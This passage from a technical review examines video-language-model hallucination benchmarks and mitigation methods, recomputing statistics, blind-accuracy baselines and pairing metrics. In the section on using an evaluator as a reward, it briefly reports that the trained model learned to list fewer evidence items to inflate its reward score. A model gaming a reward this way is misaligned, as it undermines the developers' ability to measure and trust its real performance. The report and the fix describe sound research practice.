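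SE = √[(p − g²) / n]

Here p is the share of pairs whose outcome changes and n is the number of pairs. If 10% change, the standard error is √[(0.10 − 0.007²) / 976], or 1.0 points. The lead is then about 0.7 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. It would reach two standard errors only if about 12 or fewer of the 976 pairs changed, which is unlikely for two methods that work so differently.

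The formula is approximate here because Cai and colleagues weight the five categories equally. The exact version calculates p − g² for each category, divides by that category's number of pairs, adds the five results, takes the square root and divides by five. The two versions usually give close answers when the categories are similar in size. Both treat the pairs as independent, although some share a video.

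ARP-CD's 3.71-point lead over the next best method on Video-LLaVA is much more secure, at about 2.1 standard errors even if 30% of the pairs changed. On MVBench, the standard error would be 0.5 points if 10% of answers changed, so none of the four gains over plain decoding reaches two standard errors. All four are positive, which is some reassurance that general ability did not suffer.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, and repeating an experiment can add more. Gao and colleagues report 27.46% for ViSSRes on Video-LLaVA in their main comparison and 28.28% in their tests of different settings, though both results appear to use the same settings. The difference is eight pairs, which is larger than ARP-CD's lead with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

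Relative percentages can make a gain harder to interpret. According to the abstract by Gao and colleagues, ViSSRes reduces LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on EventHallusion by 40.69%, but that figure is the relative rise in accuracy, from 48.66% to 68.46%. The error rate fell from 51.3% to 31.5%, a relative reduction of 39%. The abstract also reports an 18.36% improvement on MMVU, a test of specialist knowledge, where accuracy rose 5.6 points from 30.5%.

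### Training on yes/no checks

Training can teach a model to use visual evidence better, but it can also teach habits specific to one question format. In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (November 2025), Pu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether a caption matches a video segment, and called the result the Factual-Aware Evaluator.

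The segments come from ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities. For each one, a language model writes a caption with a deliberate error in an attribute, number, action, detail or order of events. It then corrects only that error, so the true and false captions have nearly the same wording. Pu and colleagues also remove captions with words that give away the label, because the evaluator could otherwise learn to recognise false captions from the text alone. The final set has about 117,000 examples, roughly a third of which require the evaluator to describe the segment before judging the caption.

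In a check of 400 examples, people agreed with 97.5% of the "yes" labels but only 78% of the "no" labels. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that the false captions are hard to judge, though some of these captions may be true.

On VideoHallucer, training raised overall accuracy from 67.8% to 75.4% and paired accuracy from 41.7% to 54.2%. The gap in accuracy between questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" narrowed from 22.4 points to 7.3. If half the questions have the answer "yes" and every response is "yes" or "no", the two accuracies were about 79% and 57% before training, which gives a discriminability (d′) of 0.97, and about 79% and 72% afterwards, which gives 1.38. The evaluator therefore became both less biased and better at telling true statements from false ones.

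The two kinds of training example had different effects:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Gap between "yes" and "no" | Paired accuracy | d′ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 22.4 | 41.7% | 0.97 |
| Direct answers only | 72.5% | 28.8 | 47.5% | 1.33 |
| Description before answer only | 71.6% | 6.3 | 51.6% | 1.15 |
| Both | 75.3% | 7.3 | 54.2% | 1.38 |

Training on direct answers accounts for most of the improvement in discriminability but leaves a wide gap between "yes" and "no". On HAVEN, another hallucination benchmark, however, the evaluator trained only on direct answers had a gap of only 4.6 points. A model that looks balanced on one benchmark can be strongly biased on another, so the yes-rate from a single benchmark isn't enough to judge bias.

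Pu and colleagues also tested the evaluator on multiple-choice questions from VidHalluc, a benchmark of temporal hallucinations. Training raised its accuracy from 89.2% to 90.3%, compared with 91.0% for GPT-4o. They describe this as strong generalisation to a new format, but training removed only about a tenth of the errors, compared with about a quarter on VideoHallucer.

#### Using the evaluator as a reward

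The evaluator is mainly used to help train another model, Video-DPL, which must list pieces of visual evidence with timestamps before it answers. Part of the reward is the evaluator's average confidence in those pieces. At first, the model learned to list fewer pieces, because leaving out doubtful ones raises the average. Captions involve the same trade-off between inventing less and saying more.

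Pu and colleagues changed the divisor so that one fully supported piece earns about 71% of the maximum, two earn 91% and three or more can earn all of it. They also added a reward for evidence from which a second model can recover the answer without seeing the video. Video-DPL improved on tests of reasoning, general understanding and locating events in time. But Pu and colleagues ran the hallucination benchmarks on the evaluator, not Video-DPL, so the scores don't directly show that the reward made Video-DPL hallucinate less.

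### Training on real and synthetic videos

Moving from yes/no to multiple-choice questions tests transfer across formats, but a model can pass this test and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of video. *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer across videos more directly, using clips from seven video generators, including Sora and Veo 2. Many of the clips break physical laws or common sense. In one, a watermelon explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. A model that relies on what usually happens will get questions about such clips wrong. GPT-4 grades the free-form answers, and its grades matched human grades in 99% of 200 sampled cases.

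Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of questions, separately and in combination, with a reward for answers close in meaning to the reference. They tested each version on 2,433 questions about synthetic videos.

| Training questions | Accuracy on synthetic videos | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | – |
| 3,000 about general real videos | 51.5% | +0.5 |
| 1,000 about physics in real videos | 52.2% | +1.2 |
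| 800 about synthetic videos | 53.4% | +2.4 |
| General real videos, then synthetic | 52.1% | +1.1 |
| Physics in real videos, then synthetic | 54.2% | +3.2 |

If 20% of answers changed between two versions, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 0.9 points. The gain from general real videos would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the gain from real physics videos alone would be uncertain. The 800 synthetic questions helped more than either larger set of real ones. Training on general real videos before the synthetic ones scored 1.3 points lower than training on the synthetic ones alone, though this difference could be due to chance. Random differences between training runs would make all these comparisons less certain.

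No video appears in both the training and test questions, but Li and colleagues made the 987 videos by giving the same 141 prompts to all seven generators. Unless they also kept all videos from the same prompt on one side of the split, the model could have trained on one generator's video of an exploding watermelon and been tested on another's. The gain from synthetic training would then come partly from familiarity with the scenes.

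Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning mainly on real videos, scored 50.8% and 44.2%, no better than the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model they started from. Li and colleagues conclude that such training generalises poorly to synthetic video.

The ViSSRes results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. Gao and colleagues trained ViSSRes on 3,000 real captioned clips, and it raised VideoHallu accuracy from 40.3% to 49.7% on Video-LLaVA and from 37.8% to 47.3% on LLaVA-NeXT. Both models started well below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may have had more basic errors to correct. Gao and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

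### Choosing settings on the test questions

Most mitigation methods have settings, such as the strength of a correction or the layers it affects. Choosing these settings on the same benchmark used for the headline score inflates that score, even if nobody trains on the benchmark. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1 point on VideoHallucer. The best of the ten would score about 1.1 points above their average by luck, so a lead of 0.70 points could come entirely from choosing the best setting.

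ViSSRes adds a small network that adjusts the video features before they reach the language model. A setting called λ controls how strongly its training favours features that make the reference text probable, compared with features that stay consistent between frames. Gao and colleagues tried six values on VideoHallucer with Video-LLaVA:

| λ | Paired accuracy | Yes-percentage difference |
|---|---|---|
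| 0.1 | 13.11% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 18.34% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 28.28% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 28.48% | 0.07 |
| 50 | 26.43% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 24.90% | 0.28 |

The main experiments use λ = 5. Accuracy on this benchmark closely follows how well "yes" and "no" answers are balanced, so choosing λ for the score largely means choosing it for that balance.

A change in the balance between "yes" and "no" answers could explain the whole gain on VideoHallucer. The published bias measures imply that unmodified Video-LLaVA has a hit rate of about 92% and a false-alarm rate of about 80%, if it answers every question "yes" or "no". That gives a d′ of about 0.6. Under the equal-variance model, a model with the same d′ but no bias would have a paired accuracy of 35% to 40%, well above the 28% that ViSSRes reaches. Adding a constant to the yes/no margin might therefore have worked better than ViSSRes. The estimate depends on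 rounded figures and doesn't apply to the gains on VideoHallu, where answers aren't scored as "yes" or "no".

*MultiToP* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that replaces unreliable visual tokens before the language model uses them. With Qwen3-VL-4B on VideoHallucer, a target of replacing 20% of tokens gave the best paired accuracy, 57.6%, compared with 47.7% for the unmodified model. The other targets tested, from 10% to 40%, scored between 54.5% and 57.1%, so a lucky choice of target could account for only a small part of the gain.

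A benchmark can also influence a method's design, before anyone adjusts its settings. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses VideoHallucer clips to show that models tend to concentrate attention on one frame position, whatever the video contains. Masking that frame inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model raised VideoHallucer accuracy from 27.1% to 29.3%, while masking a random frame as a control lowered it to 26.6%. This finding led to a method that strengthens attention to the other frames, so evaluating the method on VideoHallucer would partly mean testing it on the data that suggested it.

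#### What the papers report

| Method | Data used to compare settings | Measure of answer bias | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP-CD | Not stated | None | Video-MME and MVBench |
| ViSSRes | VideoHallucer | Yes-percentage difference and false-positive ratio | ActivityNet-QA and MMVU |
| MultiToP | VideoHallucer | Yes-percentage difference and false-positive ratio | ActivityNet-QA and Video-MMMU |
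| Factual-Aware Evaluator | VideoHallucer and HAVEN, for the mix of training examples | Size of the gap between "yes" and "no" accuracy, without its direction | Tested for Video-DPL, not for the evaluator |

Cai and colleagues don't publish the values of ARP-CD's settings either, including the strength of the contrast, the layer whose attention it measures and the limit on the change. They report that at least 99.7% of responses on Video-MME contained a valid answer, but don't give the equivalent figure for VideoHallucer.

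The ViSSRes and MultiToP papers both report results with different training datasets. Gao and colleagues trained ViSSRes on three datasets, and its VideoHallucer score on Video-LLaVA stayed between 27.8% and 28.6%. In *MultiToP*, Video-LLaVA's F1 score on Vript-HAL, another hallucination benchmark, rose from 34.6% to between 36.4% and 42.2%, depending on the training set. These results make it unlikely that either method depends on a single training set. They don't show how much the scores depend on settings chosen using the test benchmark, because every version uses the same settings.

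Both methods also preserved or improved general ability. MultiToP raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on ActivityNet-QA from 61.2% to 62.2%. On Vript-HAL, it raised the model's precision from 63.0% to 70.7% and its recall from 27.0% to 48.2%, so the gain in precision didn't come from saying less.

Reporting bias measures also lets readers catch errors that paired accuracy alone would not reveal. *MultiToP* reports a paired accuracy of 50.57% and a yes-percentage difference of −0.33 for DINO-HEAL on Qwen3-VL-4B. The yes-percentage difference means that the model answered "yes" to 17% of all questions. But to get 50.57% of pairs right, it must have answered "yes" to at least that share of the basic questions, or about 25% of all questions. At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong.

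## Changing or removing the video to see whether the answer depends on it

A model can answer a question about a video correctly without using the video. If the question is where a cook pours the oil and one of the options is "into the wok", the model can choose it from general knowledge. The correct answer raises the benchmark score, but it isn't evidence of resistance to hallucination, because the model would have given it whatever the cook did. To check for this, researchers can remove the video, change the event but keep the background, or keep the event but make the evidence harder to see, and then compare the model's answers.

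### Removing the video

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or video frames. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Two of the benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, use video, and the other four use still images, three of them medical or biological. The prompts didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

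The models often failed to point out that there was no image. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that didn't exist, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. These claims are all hallucinations on the wider definition, but Asadi and colleagues call them "mirages" because the model invents the whole input, not just a detail of it.

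The 70% to 80% figure overstates how much the models could work out from the text, because it is blind accuracy divided by normal accuracy, with no allowance for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting chance gives a fairer measure:

share of advantage kept = (blind accuracy − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

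*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without the video. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies it reports.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | With video | Share of accuracy kept | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 46% | 30% |
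| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 59% | 46% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 48% | 26% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 66% | 32% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 46% | 12% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 39% | 25% |

Without the video, the model kept on average 51% of its accuracy but only 29% of its advantage over chance. It kept the largest share of its accuracy on QBench-Video, but guessing alone would produce much of that score. It kept the largest share of its advantage over chance on EgoSchema.

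Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. Counts from another experiment in the paper don't fit this claim. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points.

#### How the text gives answers away

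*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a model can answer without the video. The wording may contain the answer, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it and one option is "It becomes more colorful". General knowledge may be enough to answer that a person descending a cliff relies on a rope. The model may eliminate absurd options, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor. Or it may base its answer on a typical scene that happens to match the real one, such as a cat grooming itself.

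Some categories of question are especially easy to answer without the video. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B scored 94% without it on questions about a person's attributes, because each question names the attribute it asks about.

A model can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test set, it outscored the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions came from the same source, so the model could learn their patterns without learning anything about X-rays.

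Filtering a benchmark once doesn't solve the problem. The designers of Video-MME removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but later models can answer many of those that remain. Zhang and colleagues report these text-only scores:

| Model | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
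| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Models can reportedly answer 40% to 60% of the questions from text alone, but this count includes lucky guesses. If Gemini-3.1-Pro picks at random whenever the text doesn't help, it can work out about 44% of the Video-MME answers from the text, not 58%.

Some newer benchmarks are much harder to answer without the video. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter text-only model scored 23.8%, where chance was 25%, though a stronger model might do better. Removing the answer options also helps. On the open-ended questions in *Moment-Video* (2026), six models scored between about 1% and 11% without the video.

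#### Why every video score needs a blind score

Suppose a mitigation method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 64%. If its blind accuracy (accuracy without the video) stays at 40%, the gain probably came from the video. If blind accuracy rises from 40% to 44%, the method may only have taught the model to guess better. Accuracy with the video is 64% in both cases, so developers should report blind accuracy before and after applying the method.

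Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, subtracts a model's accuracy on a black screen from its accuracy on the original video. On 462 questions from the benchmark MVBench, InternVL2-8B clearly beat Qwen2-VL-7B when the models had the video, but the two did not differ reliably on a black screen. InternVL2's lead therefore probably came from the video. Lee presents this as evidence that accuracy and dependence on the video are separate properties, but in this comparison the more accurate model also seems to have gained more from the video.

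Another check is whether accuracy also improves on questions that a model can't answer without seeing the video. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong without seeing the images or video. With 16 frames per video, average accuracy rose by 2.2 points across all questions in the three benchmarks and by 2.3 points on those that need the video. A method that only improved guessing would have gained more on the full set than on the questions that need the video.

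However, a model that can answer a question without the video may still use the visual evidence when it has the video, and reach the same answer. Asadi and colleagues nevertheless propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks.

Lucky guesses alone could account for much of that loss. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. The deletion also leaves only questions that every model answered wrongly when blind, so the cleaned set penalises prior knowledge. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing if each question has five options. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.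 Even for that comparison, it seems safer to keep the full benchmark and publish the blind score beside it.

How researchers run the blind test can change its result. Piercy and colleagues found that a black video gave nearly the same accuracy as no video. But when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without comment. Telling a model that the video is missing may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

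A strict scorer can also hide a leak. QBench-Video's official software scored one blind run at 17.3%, while a more tolerant scorer gave the same answers 50.8%. Most of the answers were letters in parentheses, which the official software rejects.

### Keeping the background and changing the event

A black screen removes everything in the original video, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which part of the picture the model was using. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, change only the event. Their benchmark, VidPair-Halluc, uses pairs of generated videos with closely matched backgrounds. A woman might fold a dress in one video and choose a dress in the other. A model that answers from the setting or the wording of the question will give the same answer for both videos and get one of them wrong.

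The language model GPT-4.1 writes a three-sentence story with a gap for the action and three actions that could fill it. An image generator makes a picture of the scene, and an image editor changes the foreground to show a different action. A video generator then turns each picture and sentence into a five-second clip, starting each new clip from the last frame of the one before. Three clips together make a 15-second video.

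The benchmark also includes pairs in which one video is the complete reverse of the other, and pairs that differ only in a clip that the designers replaced or masked. Reviewers rejected pairs if the background drifted or the difference in the event was unclear. Frames from pairs with the same background averaged 0.94 on a measure of image similarity, compared with 0.21 for random pairs.

The final set has 1,000 pairs and 11,523 questions, of which 4,000 are yes/no, 4,000 are multiple choice and 3,523 are open-ended. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and later added seven newer ones. The table shows some of their results.

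| Model | Yes/no, combined score | Multiple choice, F1 | Multiple choice, videos with every question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7% | 61.5% | 42.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 67.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.8% | 78.9% | 58.6% |
| Humans | 74.3% | 89.2% | 79.7% |

Huang, Chen and colleagues report that most models do substantially worse on VidPair-Halluc than on VidHalluc, which pairs real videos that have similar meanings but look different. They show the drop in a chart without stating its size, but the tests by Pu and colleagues described earlier allow a rough estimate. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o had accuracies on VidHalluc's multiple-choice questions about 28 and 32 points above their F1 scores on VidPair-Halluc. The estimate is rough because accuracy and F1 are different measures.

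The matched backgrounds may not be the whole reason for the loss, because VidPair-Halluc also replaces real footage with generated footage and asks different questions. A set of generated pairs with mismatched backgrounds would separate these effects. Within the benchmark, models did worse when the video changed than when the text changed, even though the footage was generated in both cases, which is some evidence that the pairing matters.

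The combined yes/no score is also hard to interpret. It averages the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair with the share of videos for which it answers every question correctly. A model that ignores the video scores zero on the first part if the two videos have different correct answers, but it can still score on the second.

This seems to have happened with VideoChat2, which scored 18.5% although its yes-rate was 46 points too low. If half the right answers are "yes", it answered "yes" only about 4% of the time. It could then have got at most about 8% of the question pairs right, so much of its score must have come from the other part. Publishing the two parts separately would remove this problem.

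### Degrading or misleading: INFACT

INFACT tests whether models keep a right answer when the video becomes harder to interpret and abandon that answer when the video no longer supports it. Yang and colleagues collected 9,800 questions in 24 categories. Half the categories cover what the video shows, such as objects, actions and the order of events. The rest also need world knowledge, with questions such as when people celebrate a festival, whether the steps of a repair are in a sensible order, or whether a generated clip breaks a physical law.

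Each model answers questions about the clean video and then about altered versions of it.

| Condition | Alterations | What happens to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual degradation | Random noise, motion blur or heavy compression | It stays right |
| Evidence corruption | Irrelevant or false captions, garbled subtitles, or noise designed to fool visual encoders | It stays right |
| Temporal intervention | Shuffled or reversed frames, for questions that depend on order | It should no longer be right |

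The Resist Rate, defined earlier, covers the first two conditions. For the third, Yang and colleagues define a Temporal Sensitivity Score, which measures how often a model stops giving its original answer once the frames are out of order, counting only the order-dependent questions it answered correctly on the clean video.

Three annotators also checked whether the alterations leave the right answer unchanged, examining 200 altered examples of each type without seeing the official answers. For every alteration except misleading captions, at least 98.5% of the examples remained answerable, and at least 99.5% of those kept the same answer. Both figures were about 94% for misleading captions, so a few apparent failures there may be reasonable responses, because the caption had changed the right answer or made the question unanswerable.

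#### Do the leaders on clean videos stay ahead?

Models that are more accurate on clean videos also tend to score higher under the altered conditions. Across the 14 models, clean accuracy and the average score under alteration have a correlation of 0.978. The two best models on clean videos, Gemini3-flash and GPT-5.1, also have the two highest averages, but they aren't the only reason for the correlation, which is still about 0.94 among the 12 open models. These results mostly contradict the abstract's claim that higher accuracy on clean videos "does not reliably translate" into reliability under the altered conditions.

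Yang and colleagues are right that the average hides important differences. The table shows results for the questions that need world knowledge.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Resist Rate, corrupted evidence | Resist Rate, degraded video | Temporal Sensitivity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier-34B | 44.1% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.8% | 78.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 54.1% | 74.7% | 79.7% | 33.7% |
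| GPT-5.1 | 67.8% | 89.3% | 90.9% | 40.2% |
| Gemini3-flash | 75.2% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 71.9% |

Tarsier-34B is more stable than Qwen3VL-8B under both kinds of interference. But it never changed a correct answer when the frame order changed, while Qwen3VL-8B did so about a third of the time.

The type of interference matters too. On questions about what the video shows, models kept on average 95% of their correct answers when the subtitles were garbled and mistimed, but only 70% when captions were injected, some of them deliberately false. The Resist Rates for compression need checking because, for each of the 14 models, they are identical to three decimal places in both halves of the benchmark. They may come from a single pooled test or from a copying error.

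Question-level measures like the Resist Rate can reveal changes that don't show up in total accuracy. In Lee's tests, heavy compression lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's total accuracy only from 61.1% to 60.2%, but some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

#### What a sensitivity of zero could mean

Eight models have a Temporal Sensitivity Score of zero on the questions that need world knowledge. Yang and colleagues attribute this to "temporal inertia", a reliance on cues that don't depend on order, but answer bias could produce the same result. For the order-dependent questions in this group, the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a sequence of steps is logical. A model that always answers "yes" would be right whenever the clean video shows the correct sequence, and would never change its answer.

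The score may also penalize correct answers to these questions. Yang and colleagues created the illogical sequences by shuffling the steps of real instructional videos. If they shuffle such a video again, the right answer will usually still be "no", but the score would count a model that keeps this answer as failing to notice the change. They don't say whether the order-dependent set excludes these questions.

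### When an answer ought to change

High stability is good only if the correct answer has stayed the same. A model that ignores the video always gives the same answer to the same question, so its Resist Rate is perfect. A high sensitivity score can be equally misleading, because a model that guesses at random will often change its answer.

INFACT's average gives equal weight to the two Resist Rates and the Temporal Sensitivity Score. The first two rows below give the scores that simple strategies would get, and the other rows give real results on questions about what the video shows.

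| Model or strategy | Resist Rate (mean of both) | Temporal Sensitivity Score | INFACT average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the video, with fixed answers | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Guesses at random among four options | 25% | 75% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3VL-32B, the best open model | 82.6% | 26.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemini3-flash | 91.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |

A model that ignored the video would therefore have a higher average than all 12 open models, in both halves of the benchmark. Its accuracy on clean videos would be poor, since the tested models scored only 26% to 31% from the text alone. But the average counts only questions that a model first answers correctly, so it doesn't reflect how few of those there are. The average should always be reported with its three components and the model's accuracy on clean videos.

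The question and the edit together determine whether the answer should change. If a video of a man in a red shirt walking left is played backwards, the shirt is still red but the man appears to move right. Shuffling the frames may make his direction impossible to determine, in which case a good model would answer that the direction is unclear. The same applies if blur hides the evidence or the video is missing.

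Some questions about time don't depend on the order of the frames. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that models answered questions about speed better with a full video than with one frame, but shuffling the frames hardly affected their accuracy. On questions about changes, such as a shift in an object's colour, shuffling lowered accuracy by 37 points. A test of sensitivity to order should use questions about changes.

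A test that edits the video should check what the model answers afterward, as well as whether the answer changed. INFACT's sensitivity score counts any change from the original answer as a success, even if the new answer is also wrong. Rahman instead compares the answer with both the original event and the reversed one. For example, if a background changes from pink to blue in the original clip, the correct answer for the reversed clip is "from blue to pink". A model that gives this answer has followed the video, whereas an unrelated answer shows only that the edit disrupted the model's response.

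Two families of models with similar scores differed in this respect. A model receives each frame with a position code that marks its place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but left the codes in their original order. Qwen3-VL mostly followed the pictures and gave the reversed answer at 2.4 times the rate expected by chance. Molmo2 followed the codes rather than the pictures and described the forward event, which it hadn't been shown. This test requires access to a model's internals, so it works only on open models.

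For most purposes, the best measure is a stricter form of paired accuracy. It uses pairs of original and edited videos whose right answers differ, and gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that ignores the video and gives the same answer twice scores zero, and one that guesses randomly among four options scores about 6%. A second set of pairs, in which the right answer stays the same, would test stability separately, so that a high stability score couldn't offset a failure to respond to changes in the video.

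### Whether edited videos are a fair test

Ordinary videos rarely contain black screens, shuffled frames or captions that contradict the picture. A model might fail on such inputs because they are unlike anything in its training data, even if it uses the evidence in ordinary videos well. INFACT's human check doesn't rule this out, because a clip can remain clear to people and still disrupt a visual encoder.

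Rahman's controls suggest that the strangeness of reversed videos isn't the main explanation for the results with them. Both families could process the reversed clips when the position codes matched the new order of the frames. But when six of the seven models gave a wrong answer about a reversed clip, they chose the forward version of the event 59% to 75% of the time, compared with about 37% if their errors had been random. These models seem biased towards forward events, a weakness that ordinary footage would seldom expose.

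Researchers can estimate the effect of the edit itself by applying it where the answer shouldn't change. Yang and colleagues did this for seven models by shuffling and reversing videos whose questions don't depend on order. The models changed 4.5% to 9% of their correct answers, compared with 14% to 28% on the order-dependent questions. The difference between these rates is better evidence of sensitivity to order than the rate on order-dependent questions alone.

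A similar control would help with generated pairs. The designers could run a video through the same editing process without changing the event, then count how many answers change. They could also film two actions in the same room from a fixed camera, which would match the backgrounds without using generated footage. With video agents, researchers can keep the footage natural by replacing the time window the agent selected with another part of the same video.

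The objection is stronger when these scores are used to estimate everyday performance. VidPair-Halluc contains only short generated clips, and a model's error rate on them is weak evidence of its error rate on hour-long recordings of real events. The objection matters less when testing whether an answer depends on a particular piece of evidence, since an experimenter has to change that evidence to find out. Blind scores largely avoid the objection, because if a model answers correctly without any video, the text was enough, even though a video test with no video is unusual.

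## Replacing one stage of a video agent, and a metric that stops working

A video agent searches a long recording for the relevant moment, looks at frames from it and then answers. If the search finds the wrong moment, the answer may be false even though the agent described the frames correctly, and a benchmark that scores only the answer can't show where the error began. Gong and colleagues tested this by replacing the stretch of video that a system had chosen with the correct stretch or a wrong one. They also found that a hallucination metric that separated systems on one set of videos gave nearly every answer the same result on another.

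### Five systems in conflicting orders

They first compared five systems on existing benchmarks. One benchmark, *CG-Bench* (2024), has 12,129 questions about 1,219 long videos and marks the part of each video that contains the evidence. The table shows four of the scores. Lower is better for hallucination cost, and higher is better for the other scores.

| System | CG-Bench accuracy | ARGUS hallucination cost | ELV-Halluc accuracy | VideoHallucer paired accuracy |
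|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4% | 55.5% | 8.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2% | 51.2% | 14.2% | 49.6% |
| Video-R1 | 35.3% | 66.2% | 15.2% | 42.6% |
| VideoMind-7B | 38.4% | 55.6% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| EVA | 40.2% | 53.1% | 0.6% | 39.1% |

EVA has the second-lowest hallucination cost when it writes captions for ARGUS, but the lowest paired accuracy on VideoHallucer's yes/no questions. If hallucination resistance were a single trait, the two benchmarks should roughly agree. EVA's strong tendency to answer "yes" probably explains the conflict, since it makes EVA fail many pairs on VideoHallucer but has no direct equivalent in captioning.

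The contrast may be even sharper than the table shows. Gong and colleagues state that EVA's scores come from runs with at most four requests for frames. The VideoHallucer score does, but the ARGUS figure matches their appendix's result for six. With four, the ARGUS cost is 48.8%, the lowest of the five.

Five systems are still too few to show that the two benchmarks measure unrelated things. The rank correlation between them is 0.30 with the published figures and −0.10 with EVA's four-request result. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, so only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be convincing. EVA and Video-R1 are also both built on Qwen2.5-VL, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

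Differences within VideoHallucer are easier to establish. The appendix gives results for seven categories, and the percentages fit 976 pairs in the benchmark's usual five categories plus 224 in two others, "fact detection" and "interaction". This total explains why the overall scores are multiples of 1/1,200. On the usual 976 pairs alone, EVA scores 42.6%, Video-R1 43.6% and VideoMind 52.8%.

A system's bias also changes direction between categories. On questions about the order of events, VideoMind gets 56.3% of basic questions and 88.6% of hallucinated ones right, so it leans towards answering "no". On factual questions that go beyond the video, it gets 90.0% and 33.0% right, so it leans strongly towards "yes".

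### Scores too low to take at face value

EVA scores 0.6% on ELV-Halluc, far below the score expected from random guessing. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to test whether models attach a detail to the wrong event. Its 200 videos last 11 minutes on average, and each shows a series of separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. A model must answer only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a caption is totally correct.

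Each true caption is paired with two false ones. One borrows a detail from another event in the same video, and the other includes a detail that appears nowhere in it. In a basketball video, for example, the first might name a player from a different play, and the second a player who never appears. As on VideoHallucer, a model must judge both captions in a pair correctly to earn credit, so random guessing scores 25% and giving the same answer every time scores zero.

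If a model is fooled more often by borrowed details than by invented ones, it may be mixing up events that it saw correctly. Lu and colleagues measure this with the SAH ratio, named after "semantic aggregation hallucination":

SAH ratio = (accuracy with invented details − accuracy with borrowed details) / (1 − accuracy with borrowed details)

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a ratio of zero, even though a lower ratio is supposed to be better. EVA's ratio of −0.5% in the tests by Gong and colleagues means little for the same reason. If they used the standard 3,200 pairs, the ratio is based on about 20 pairs answered correctly.

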